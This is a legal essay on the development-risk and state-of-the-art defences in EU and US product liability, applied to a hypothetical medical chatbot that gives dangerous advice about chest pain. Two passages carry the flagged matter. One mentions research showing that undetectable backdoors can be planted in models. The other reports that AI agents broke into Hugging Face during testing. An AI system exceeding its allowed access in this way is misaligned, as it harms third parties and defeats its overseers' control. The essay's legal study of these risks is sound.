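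The National Blood Authority argued that the defence existed to protect producers who had done nothing wrong. It relied on Article 7(b), which frees a producer from liability if the product was probably sound when it left the factory. "Defect" in that provision must mean a defect in the particular item, and the authority said the word should have the same meaning in the development-risk defence. It also stressed that, unlike a company, it could not stop supplying blood. The claimants replied that the directive's purpose was to protect consumers and that courts should read exceptions to it narrowly. In their view, scientists had discovered the existence of the defect as soon as they knew that some donations carried hepatitis.

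Burton found for the claimants on 26 March 2001. He held that once accessible knowledge reveals a risk, the producer "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if it cannot identify the dangerous items. He rejected the authority's attempt to extend the defence from unknown dangers to known ones. Unlike the BGH, he accepted that a producer could use the defence for an occasional manufacturing fault of a kind nobody had yet recognised, but it would lose that protection once the problem became known.

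A known risk can help a producer in another way. If the public knows about a danger and accepts it, as with alcohol or sharp knives, the product may not be defective, and the producer then needs no defence. The blood authority could not rely on this because doctors knew about the hepatitis risk but did not tell patients unless they asked, and patients rarely did. Burton held that the public was entitled to expect blood free from infection. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the danger, because he thought that would bring fault back into the law.

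Legal scholars had disagreed about the defence before the case. In 1985 Simon Whittaker wrote that a producer would not be liable for a virus it could not detect in blood, and in 1993 Jane Stapleton thought the defence seemed to protect producers even from some well-known risks. In 2000 an Australian appeal court applied a similar law to oysters carrying hepatitis A. The court asked whether anyone could have found the virus in the particular oysters sold, and the consumer lost. The Australian wording supported that reading more than the directive's did, because it referred to "that defect" in the goods at issue. Most of the scholars Burton cited favoured the claimants. One of them, Christopher Newdick, argued that excusing producers for dangers they knew about would largely repeat the law of negligence, which the directive was meant to improve on.

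Burton's reading fits the 1985 compromise better. Supporters of the defence argued that producers could not insure against dangers they could not foresee. A blood service that expects 1% to 3% of its donations to carry hepatitis can estimate how many patients will fall ill, and can insure against the cost or set money aside. Strict liability may be hard on a service that has to supply blood, but the alternative is to leave the whole loss with the patients who happened to receive infected blood.

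The British government decided not to appeal. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a health minister, told Parliament that an appeal might have clarified the law but would have prolonged the claimants' uncertainty (Hansard, 2001). The BGH had also seen no need to refer its case to the European Court of Justice, so neither dispute produced a ruling binding on courts across Europe. The English and German judgments carry more weight than the Dutch one because the judges explained why a known risk should fall outside the defence.

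### Exclusions and successes

Finland and Luxembourg used their power to exclude the defence for all products. According to Izquierdo Grau, other countries excluded it only for certain products: Spain for medicines and food, and France and Germany for blood products and pharmaceuticals. The maker of a drug like thalidomide could therefore not rely on the defence in Germany or Spain, however hard the danger had been to discover. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, keeps the defence but changes the rules on exclusions.

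The defence has rarely succeeded. Of the European rulings on it that Burton reviewed in 2001, only one, from Amsterdam, had accepted it. There were few rulings, though the directive had by then been in force in most member states for ten to fifteen years.

The small number of successes does not by itself prove that the defence is almost useless. Some injured people may never sue because they expect the defence to succeed, and others may settle. Producers can also win before a court has to consider the defence. In *Richardson v LRC Products*, an English case about a condom that broke, the judge dismissed the claim on other grounds. He added that the defence would have failed anyway, because it should not protect a producer from "a defect of a known character" merely because no test can reveal the defect every time.

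The narrow wording is probably a larger reason. The defence matters only if the product was dangerous enough to be defective, and the producer must then show that no accessible research, including research from other industries, had revealed the danger. If a single published warning defeats the defence, as Tesauro thought, the producer may have to argue about how specific the warning was. A paper reporting that a coating gives off poisonous gas would clearly count against the pan company, but a general remark that new coatings can have unexpected effects should not, because otherwise almost no new product could qualify for the defence.

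The cases do not settle whether a dangerous answer from an AI model counts as a known risk if the developer already knew that the model sometimes gave such answers but could not predict or explain them.

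## Whether an unexplained AI fault counts as undiscoverable

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), adapts the development-risk defence to products that companies keep updating after sale. No court has yet applied it to an AI system, so we can only predict how the chest-pain case would end.

As first published, the directive covered only products released after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive covered only those released before that date, so neither covered a product released on the day itself. A correction published on 7 May 2026 closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Suppose the medical-advice company launches its assistant in the EU on 1 February 2027, and the user with chest pain asks the question on 20 May.

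### The chest-pain claim

The user first has to show that the assistant is a product. Article 4 expressly includes software. One of the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, adds that software counts even if it runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. But the same recital, in the text adopted as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), excludes information, and the company's lawyers will surely argue that advice to wait is only information. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The argument is weaker for the assistant, because a newspaper prints a fixed text, whereas the assistant's software composes a new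 answer each time it runs, and the recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

If the company built the assistant on another developer's model, the user may also be able to sue that developer as the manufacturer of a defective component.

The user's injury falls under Article 6, which covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to most private property and the loss of private data. The user can claim lost wages and, if national law allows it, compensation for pain and suffering. Someone who only lost money by following a chatbot's investment advice could not claim under the directive.

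The user must next show that the assistant was defective. Under Article 7, the court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users. A seller of medical advice can foresee that frightened people will describe their symptoms oddly.

The court also considers how the company presents the product, so a safety claim can hurt the company. If it advertises the assistant with statement A, "Our assistant is safe", the public may expect more than it would of an experimental tool for looking up medical terms. Statement B, about the 3,000 conversations, raises expectations less because it reports a test, although the word "representative" encourages people to expect similar results at home. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so the user need not have read either statement. Warnings do less to lower expectations because, according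 to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An assistant that told someone having a heart attack to wait would probably still be defective, even if a warning told users to consult a doctor.

However, one wrong answer may not be enough to make a product defective. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI products fit the traditional test badly because they exhibit "behavior" instead of static conditions, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). The law has no standards for how products should behave, as it does for people. The company will point out that doctors sometimes send heart patients home too, and the directive does not settle whether a court should judge this one answer or the assistant's whole record. When the symptom signals an emergency, a court may well focus on the one answer. Article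 7 also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and few people would excuse a smoke alarm for missing one fire because it had detected others.

The company holds most of the evidence. Once the user has shown that the claim is plausible, Article 9 requires the company, on request, to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The user would want the record of the conversation, the test results and any earlier complaints about chest pain. A court can protect trade secrets and order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when it includes a file of many billions of numbers. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect. But Article 9 covers only evidence the company has, so the company does not breach it by failing to provide an explanation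 of the model that nobody has.

The user still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier in several situations. For example, a court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, such as the exploding glass bottle mentioned in the recitals. Advice to stay at home with crushing chest pain might qualify as an obvious malfunction if doctors agree that no competent adviser would give it.

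Another presumption seems designed for opaque systems. It applies if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the user to prove a defect, or its link to the injury, and the user shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The user would still need ordinary evidence, such as other bad answers to similar questions and a cardiologist's opinion on what timely treatment would have achieved. The company may rebut the presumption but will find that hard without an explanation of its own, so opacity helps the user at this stage.

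The assistant company cannot use its terms of service to avoid this liability, because Article 15 prevents contracts from excluding or limiting liability to an injured person. It can generally still agree with the model's developer on which of them finally pays.

### How updates move the date

If the user proves all this, the company can use the development-risk defence, now in Article 11(1)(e). Under the 1985 directive, this defence depended on the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the product's release. The new directive adds the period "in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. For an assistant that runs on the company's own servers, this period covers the whole time the assistant is in use.

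Suppose that in April 2027 university researchers publish a paper showing that the model behind the assistant mistakes a regional expression for chest pain for a complaint about indigestion. Under the old directive, the paper would have come too late to count against a product released in February. Under the new directive, it counts against the company on 20 May, because the company could have updated the assistant in the meantime. The new directive gives no grace period for reading the paper and preparing a fix. By 20 May the company also has more than three months of real conversations to search.

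The company might argue that it can choose the earlier date, since Article 11(1)(e) joins the two dates with "or". That reading would make the added words useless, because knowledge usually grows and every manufacturer would choose the day of release. A more awkward problem is that control continues after the accident, and the article does not expressly exclude what researchers discover in June. A court would presumably disregard a June discovery, because no update that month could have helped someone injured in May.

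If the company had instead given a hospital a copy of the software that the company could no longer update, its control would have ended then, and the April paper would not count. Under Article 11(2), a company that keeps control also cannot escape liability by showing that the fault came from a later software update or from its failure to supply an update necessary for safety.

### Finding a fault without explaining it

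The defence in Article 11(1)(e) depends on whether anyone could have discovered the fault. The company's engineers would not establish it by testifying, even truthfully, that nobody can explain why the assistant told the user to wait. Doctors linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome without being able to explain the connection. Likewise, anyone with some medical knowledge can type the user's question, read the reply and discover that the assistant gives dangerous advice, without knowing how the model works internally.

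People can also fully understand a fault and still be unable to find it, as with the hairline cracks in the German water bottles. But explanations can help people find faults. If researchers knew which internal processes led the model to confuse chest pain with indigestion, they could work out which other phrases would confuse it. Interpretability tools are therefore part of the scientific knowledge that a court may consider. If a published tool would have revealed the fault, the company can't defend itself by saying it never used the tool, so the defence should become harder to establish as the tools improve.

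Opacity also makes it harder for the company to prove that no accessible method would have exposed the fault. Engineers who don't know what caused the fault will struggle to rule out that a different test would have caught it.

### How broadly to describe the fault

Whether anyone could have discovered the fault depends a good deal on how the lawyers describe it. The user's lawyer will say that the assistant, like everything built on a large language model, sometimes gives dangerous answers to unforeseen questions. Developers knew this long before February 2027. If that is the defect, the defence fails for every such product from the day it is released.

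That description seems too broad to defeat the defence. Like a general remark about new pan coatings, it gives a tester nothing to look for. However, a warning that new coatings may surprise people is speculation, whereas developers have repeatedly watched their models give dangerous answers. The recitals also support the user. Under them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes. The lawmakers evidently did not regard unpredictability as an excuse, although recitals are not binding and this passage is about products that keep learning after release.

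The company's lawyer will prefer to describe the fault narrowly, as this version of the assistant telling someone with chest pain to wait in response to these particular words. Perhaps nobody knew about that fault before 20 May, but the company must still prove that nobody could have found out.

Suppose that one in 50,000 of the ways in which users describe chest pain produces the dangerous answer. If the company draws n such descriptions at random, and its reviewers recognise a dangerous answer when they see one, its chance of finding the fault at least once is

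1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n

With 3,000 descriptions, the company has about a 6% chance of finding the fault. With 150,000 the chance is about 95%, and with a million the company would almost certainly find it. Other language models can write the variations and check the replies, and the cost of testing is still no excuse. A company that tried 3,000 questions across all of medicine would struggle to prove that more testing could not have found the problem.

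The developer could reply that nobody can test everything. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^45 different fifteen-word strings, and although most are nonsense, no tester could get through the rest. Anyone who found the one wording that triggers the fault would have been lucky. This is a fair point about a fault that only obscure questions reveal, but it is much less persuasive about a fault in answers on chest pain, which anyone testing a medical assistant would try early on.

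Some faults may be impossible to find with any available method. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it that no efficient test will detect. The model behaves normally until an input contains the right hidden signal. If a malicious contractor had planted such a backdoor in the assistant's model, the company could call experts to testify that no known test would have found it, and the defence would have its best chance of succeeding. The user's lawyer would answer that researchers had been writing about backdoors for years, and the two sides would again argue about how broadly to describe the fault. But if the company's engineers can reproduce the dangerous answer just by retyping the question, the fault is not of this kind.

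### Knowing that a system will fail somewhere

The company's best reply to the broad description is that engineers can know a system will fail somewhere without knowing where. They cannot correct a fault, or warn users about it, until they know what it is. The lawmakers also expressly included AI systems in the directive and kept the defence in the same text. They are unlikely to have done so if the common knowledge that AI sometimes fails were enough to defeat it.

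Mr Justice Burton rejected a similar argument in the English blood case, but the company can fairly say its position is different. The blood authority knew of one disease and roughly how often it occurred, while a chatbot can go wrong in many unrelated ways.

Describing the fault at a level between the two extremes answers most of this objection. In the chest-pain case, the fault is that the system falsely reassures a user who describes an emergency symptom in unusual words. A company that describes the fault this way knows what to test, can estimate how often it happens, and can insure against the harm or set money aside. It is hard to believe that a seller of medical advice had never thought of this fault.

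The reply is stronger when nobody has connected a type of harm with the product. In 2025 journalists and psychiatrists began reporting on users whose delusions seemed to grow during long conversations with chatbots. A developer sued over a product from early 2023 could plausibly have said that nobody knew of the danger then. But in August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a medical journal that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. If one published warning is enough to defeat the defence, as Advocate General Tesauro thought, developers could not have used that defence from then on. So the defence can still apply to AI, but probably not for very long after people start using a product.

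### One model in many copies

In *Boston Scientific* (case C-503/13), the European Court of Justice considered products that might contain a fault, although the case was not about the development-risk defence. The manufacturer had found that a component in its pacemakers and implantable defibrillators might fail. The devices were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal, according to *what constitutes defective product*, by the law firm Michelmores. Surgeons replaced some of the devices, and German health insurers sued the manufacturer for the cost of the operations.

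Nobody had proved that the particular devices the surgeons removed were faulty. West (2015) explains in *Defective Products* that the judges had to decide whether a device could be defective merely because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, and whether the cost of surgery counted as damage. On 5 March 2015 the court ruled that all the devices in such a group could be classed as defective, and that the manufacturer had to pay for operations necessary to overcome the defect. *Don't skip a beat* quotes the court's reasoning that patients were entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety because of the devices' function and their own vulnerability.

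Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling went. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining medical devices with a raised risk of early failure. In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety* read it more broadly, as holding that the probability of a defect can make a product defective. The recitals to the new directive allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, but they mention this in connection with especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining devices. A medical assistant that advises people with chest pain is arguably similar.

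The reasoning is in one respect easier to apply to copies of a model, because they contain exactly the same numbers, while one pacemaker may have a weak component that another from the same production line lacks. If the assistant mishandles a phrase for one user, everyone using the same version with the same settings faces the same risk. The user with chest pain could therefore cite bad answers that the assistant gave to other people as evidence. Evidence from a different product built on the same model would be weaker, because its maker may have added other instructions or filters.

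But *Boston Scientific* involved an abnormally high risk. A fault in every copy may still cause harm only once in ten million conversations, and a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect better. A court can compare a pacemaker's failure rate with the normal rate for pacemakers, but medical chatbots have no accepted normal rate, so the two sides would probably argue about whether to compare the assistant with a doctor, a telephone advice line or another chatbot.

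The company's development-risk defence is weaker because all copies of a model are the same. The blood authority could not tell which bags were infected, but once someone discovers and publishes a fault in one copy of a model, people know that every other copy has it too.

### Keeping, narrowing or abolishing the defence

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, made up largely of law professors, recommended denying the defence to producers of new digital technology. The group's reasoning, which closely fits opaque systems, was that producers should not be able to argue that a defect was unforeseeable if they could predict that unforeseen developments might occur.

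Abolishing the defence would give companies a stronger reason to search for unknown faults, since they would pay for the ones they missed. The main argument for keeping it is still the one from 1979, that insurers cannot price a danger nobody has imagined. That argument is weaker for AI than for a new drug because insurers already know that models give bad answers, although they may not have enough past claims to set a sensible premium.

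The lawmakers narrowed the defence by making continuing control count against the manufacturer and, in Article 18, by letting member states exclude the defence in some circumstances. A country with an existing exclusion, such as Finland, may keep it if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, show that it is proportionate and serves the public interest, and then wait up to six months while the Commission considers it. A government could probably exclude the defence for medical AI, but an exclusion covering all software would be harder to justify.

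Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Article 3 mostly forbids them to make its rules stricter or milder. If a country misses the deadline, an injured user there would have to rely on existing national law, because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has written it into national law. Courts must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

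European politicians are still arguing about a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have helped people suing under national rules that require proof of fault, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. It would not have changed the development-risk defence, but it could have helped people whose losses the product directive does not cover, such as victims of discrimination.

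The European Parliament split over reviving AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. From 9 December, AI companies will be liable for defective products under the same directive as charger makers, so the comparison is a little unfair to existing law. Van Sparrentak's stronger point was that liability should also cover development and testing. The new directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service, so it may not cover a model that does damage during a laboratory's own tests. Such damage is no longer a remote possibility, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that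 hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for harm before a system's commercial release.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. That law regulates AI systems but does not give injured people a right to compensation. It can still help them in court, because under Article 10 of the product directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. But parts of the AI Act are not yet in force, and a recent package of amendments delayed a core part of it. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal of the liability proposal during the same debate.

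The new directive does not apply in England and Wales, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force. The Act covers AI built into a physical product, but whether it covers standalone software is unsettled, as the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU rules by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so users there may soon have a clearer claim than users in England and Wales.

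The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals, summarised on its *Product liability* page, would extend the Act to software and AI systems. Courts could presume a defect, unless the producer disproved it, and use a "risk-sharing mechanism" where proof is exceptionally difficult. The commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The law firm Freshfields noted that the commission's terms of reference had already raised the possibility of changing the development-risk defence because companies can keep updating software.

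The details of that change could matter a good deal, because under the British wording of the defence, an AI company could argue that no developer of similar products would be expected to find one odd phrase among so many. That is easier to prove than the claim that nobody could have found it. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. So if the chest-pain accident happened in London in May 2027, the user would probably still have to argue about whether the assistant was a product at all.

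## State-of-the-art arguments in American product liability

If the chest-pain accident happened in the United States, the company could not rely on a single national rule like the EU's development-risk defence. Product liability there is mainly state law, and states differ on who should pay when nobody could have discovered the danger. Lawyers argue this question using the term "state of the art", which some courts take to mean the best knowledge or technology available anywhere at the time and others take to mean the industry's usual practice.

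American courts usually consider what the maker could have known when they decide whether a product was defective, whereas European courts find a defect first and then consider the state-of-the-art defence.

### The tests for a defect

Many state courts borrow from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a chipped neck, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. The same test applies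 to warning defects, with a reasonable instruction or warning in place of the alternative design.

A risk is foreseeable if the maker knew about it or could reasonably have found out by the time of sale. The maker does not have to foresee the particular accident. A ladder company can foresee that people will stand on the top step without knowing who will fall off. Because the design and warning tests cover only foreseeable risks, they generally exclude dangers that nobody could have discovered.

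A reasonable alternative design is a practical version of the product that would have been safer at an acceptable cost. For a table saw, it might be a saw with a guard over the blade. The alternative must not create dangers as serious as those it removes, so a guard that often threw wood at the operator's face would not count.

Some states also use the older consumer expectations test, which a product fails if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed claimants to show either that a product fails this test or that its design caused the injury. If they show the latter, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

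A court would probably treat the dangerous answer about chest pain as a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. Although the company never intended its assistant to give that answer, every copy of the model contains the same numbers, and the company released the model it meant to release. In a design defect case, the company could argue about whether the danger was knowable.

The company might also invoke comment k, a note to section 402A of the earlier Restatement (Second), published in 1965. Comment k shields sellers of "unavoidably unsafe products" from strict liability if they prepare the product properly and give a proper warning. These are products that nobody can make safe for their ordinary use with present knowledge. The comment's example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often did serious harm but was worth using because rabies was fatal. The comment also covers new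 or experimental drugs for which "there can be no assurance of safety", if experience so far justifies selling them.

A language model arguably fits comment k's description of an unavoidably unsafe product, because nobody yet knows how to build one that never gives dangerous advice. But courts have applied comment k mostly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and the company would have to show that the benefits justified the risk. A patient bitten by a rabid dog had no alternative to the vaccine, but someone with chest pain can call an ambulance instead of asking the model. The company would also struggle to call its product unavoidably unsafe after advertising it with statement A, "Our assistant is safe."

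### Asbestos and grey teeth

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court heard six cases in which workers, and relatives of workers who had died, sued makers and distributors of asbestos products over exposure that in some cases dated back to the 1930s. The companies said American doctors had not recognised the danger from asbestos insulation until the 1960s. Before then, they said, people believed that asbestos endangered only textile-mill workers, who breathed far more of the dust. A Texas judge had concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey court assumed the companies' account was true and considered whether it would excuse them.

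On 7 July 1982, in Beshada v. Johns-Manville, the New Jersey Supreme Court held unanimously that asbestos companies sued in strict liability for failing to warn could not argue that the danger had been undiscoverable when they sold their products. The judges treated this as a claim that the companies had behaved reasonably, which was a defence to negligence. Strict liability depended instead on whether the product was reasonably safe. The judges compared a warning to a seatbelt, which makes a useful car safer at little cost. They also quoted the legal scholar Page Keeton, who had asked why a maker should be liable for a risk that only a genius could discover but not for an equally serious one that nobody could.

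Legal scholars heavily criticized the ruling, and the same court retreated from it two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor and pharmacist, had treated her childhood infections with Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic, between 1960 and 1963, and her teeth turned grey. Her expert cited a 1956 report that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice, and a 1959 article in which 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis had dark stains on their teeth after massive doses. Lederle's expert replied that these children were a special case, and that Declomycin had been on sale only since 1959, too short a time for stained permanent teeth to appear.

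The company proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 1962. The FDA at first left Declomycin out because it had almost no clinical evidence about that drug. Eight doctors complained to the company in 1963, and the warning appeared that December. A jury found for the company.

On 30 July 1984 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the company had plainly known of the danger by the end of 1962 and kept selling the drug without a warning. But the judges held that a maker need warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about. A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger, they wrote, "warns one of nothing". They rejected blanket protection for prescription drugs under comment k, and added that even an unavoidably unsafe drug needs a proper warning.

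Judges made the state-of-the-art defence hard to use. Because the maker knows the field best, it must prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. Courts hold it to the standard of an expert. It may have to issue a warning once a substantial number of doctors or consumers have complained, even if no one has proved the cause. If it learns of a danger after the sale, it may also have to take reasonable steps to tell people who already have the product.

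The judges confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), a federal court held that asbestos manufacturers still could not use the state-of-the-art defence against strict liability claims under New Jersey law. For other products, the model jury instructions published by New Jersey Courts still follow *Feldman*. Under those instructions, a maker that proves it could not have known of a danger had no duty to warn of it, but jurors must treat the maker as an expert in its field.

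California's leading case also involved asbestos. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, said he had developed lung disease after working near people installing and removing insulation. An appeal court held that the manufacturers could not present state-of-the-art evidence, because it concerned their conduct rather than the product. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* on 30 May 1991. It held that a maker is strictly liable for failing to warn only if the risk was known or could have been discovered, given the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the day.

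The majority insisted that this still differed from negligence. If a maker's own tests showed that a product was harmless, but other scientists had found a danger, the maker might reasonably decide not to warn. It could then escape a negligence claim but would still be strictly liable. Justice Stanley Mosk thought the distinction often made little practical difference, since liability depended on knowledge under either theory. He would have excluded state-of-the-art evidence whenever the claimant could prove that the maker actually knew of the danger.

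*Anderson* may favour manufacturers more than European law does, at least on Advocate General Tesauro's reading, because a single scientist's warning may not count as generally recognised knowledge in California. The claimant in California must also prove that the danger was known or knowable, whereas in New Jersey the manufacturer must prove that it was not.

### Why most courts require a knowable danger

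A maker cannot describe a danger that nobody can know about. If courts treated every product without a warning as defective, anyone hurt by an unlabelled product could recover damages. But if any warning were enough, makers could print one so broad that it told users nothing. The California Supreme Court also repeated a concern from an earlier drug case that companies would hesitate to develop new products if later discoveries could make them liable for old ones, and it shared the European worry about insuring against unknowable hazards.

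In *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court had already answered some of these points. The judges said they were deciding who should pay, not ordering companies to do the impossible, and they preferred that the companies and their customers pay rather than the injured workers. They accepted that unknown hazards might raise insurance premiums across all industries, and thought this was "not a bad result". They also doubted that jurors could sensibly decide what scientists might have discovered decades earlier, even with help from historians of science.

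The best argument made by opponents of the state-of-the-art defense was that it discourages research. What people know about a product at a given time depends partly on how much its makers have spent studying it, and a company that can escape liability for undiscovered dangers has less reason to look for them. This argument is especially strong for AI, because a developer usually has much better access to its own model than outside researchers do. If the developer spends little on testing and interpretability, it may later say truthfully that nobody knew about a fault.

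The stricter view has nevertheless become less common. Courts in Hawaii, Louisiana and Missouri held in the 1980s that state-of-the-art evidence was irrelevant to strict liability, but legislators overrode those rulings in Louisiana and Missouri within a few years. The highest court in Massachusetts gave up this view in 1998.

For a design or warning claim, the majority rule seems fair as long as courts treat a danger as knowable when an available test would have revealed it. A developer then could not benefit from skipping an ordinary test, though it could still benefit from failing to invent a better one. The majority rule does not resolve that part of the New Jersey judges' argument.

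### What the company could have warned about

The unproven allegations in a pending lawsuit resemble the fictional accident. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in a lung artery.

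In the fictional case, the company could not have warned users that one particular wording would produce advice to wait unless it had found that fault. But it could have known that language models sometimes miss emergencies when people describe them in unusual ways. It could have told users: "This assistant can miss a heart attack. If you have chest pain, call 911 now, even if the assistant tells you to wait." The company could have written that warning without explaining the model's internal workings.

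Many chatbots carry a general notice that AI can make mistakes. The company would argue that this warning covered the accident. The user would reply that it could just as well refer to a misspelled name or a wrong date, and gave no reason to distrust calm, specific advice about chest pain. The user probably has the better argument, because a warning should describe the danger well enough for people to avoid it.

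The warning also has to appear at a useful moment. If the company displays it only when the software detects a description of chest pain, the unusual wording that causes the model to fail may also block the warning. A short notice above every medical conversation avoids this problem, although people tend to stop reading notices they see every day.

The user must also show that a better warning would have changed what happened. Some states, including New Jersey, help the user by presuming that people read and follow adequate warnings. A warning does not always protect the company from liability, because under the Restatement (Third), a maker that can reasonably remove a danger by design should generally do so instead of only warning about it.

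### Showing a safer design without an explanation

The user's lawyers can propose a change to the product around the model rather than a repair to the model itself. For example, a second model could read each message and show the emergency number whenever the message might describe a heart attack. Engineers can test whether this works without knowing why the original model failed.

Suppose the lawyers obtain the version that was running on the day of the accident. Their expert enters the user's question 200 times and gets advice to wait 140 times. With the second model in place, the expert gets that advice only 6 times in 200. This drop from 70% to 3% is good evidence that the change would have prevented the injury.

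The company can answer that almost anyone could design a filter for one sentence after seeing the accident. The expert should therefore also test the filter on descriptions that weren't used to design it. The company will also want to know how the filter affects users who have no emergency. Suppose that in 10,000 ordinary medical conversations it catches five emergencies that the original assistant missed, but also sends 200 people with harmless complaints to hospital. That is 40 unnecessary trips for each emergency caught. Jurors might accept that ratio for heart attacks, but the company could reasonably argue that repeated false alarms would teach users to ignore the assistant.

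The company can also argue that, because the model is opaque, retraining it could create a new fault elsewhere. If the proposed change involves retraining, the expert would need to run broad new tests for such faults, and even clean results would not rule out rare ones. A separate filter is an easier change to defend because it leaves the original model alone.

The alternative must also have been available in time. A user injured in May could not rely on a filter that requires a model released in June. Under the Restatement, the alternative must have been available when the product was sold or distributed. But an online assistant never leaves the company's servers, and courts have not settled whether each update, or even each conversation, counts as a new distribution.

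The claimant may not always have to propose an alternative design. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) allows a jury to infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens only when a product is defective. The classic example is a new car whose brakes suddenly fail. A jury might draw the same inference if an AI assistant told someone with obvious heart-attack symptoms to stay at home, but the company would argue that even good doctors sometimes misjudge chest pain.

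California's consumer-expectations test may be even more useful. Justice Allen Broussard, concurring in the result in *Anderson*, stressed that state-of-the-art evidence might be irrelevant under that test. He cited the case of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome after using a tampon in the ordinary way. Because she relied only on consumer expectations, the maker was not entitled to a jury instruction that it had no duty to warn of unknown dangers.

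If the chest-pain user could do the same, the company's ignorance of the fault would not matter. However, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products that ordinary people have enough experience with to form a definite expectation of safety. People may have no clear idea how often a medical chatbot should be right. But jurors can judge without an engineer's help what a medical adviser should say about crushing chest pain, so the user has a reasonable chance of getting the claim to a jury.

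### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only if the assistant is a product. American courts have generally been reluctant to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose what to eat. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that failed to work as designed might also be a product.

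Megan Garcia brought the best-known chatbot case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on characters in an app made by Character Technologies, and that the app lacked proper protections for children. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

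Conway was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges are free to reject it.

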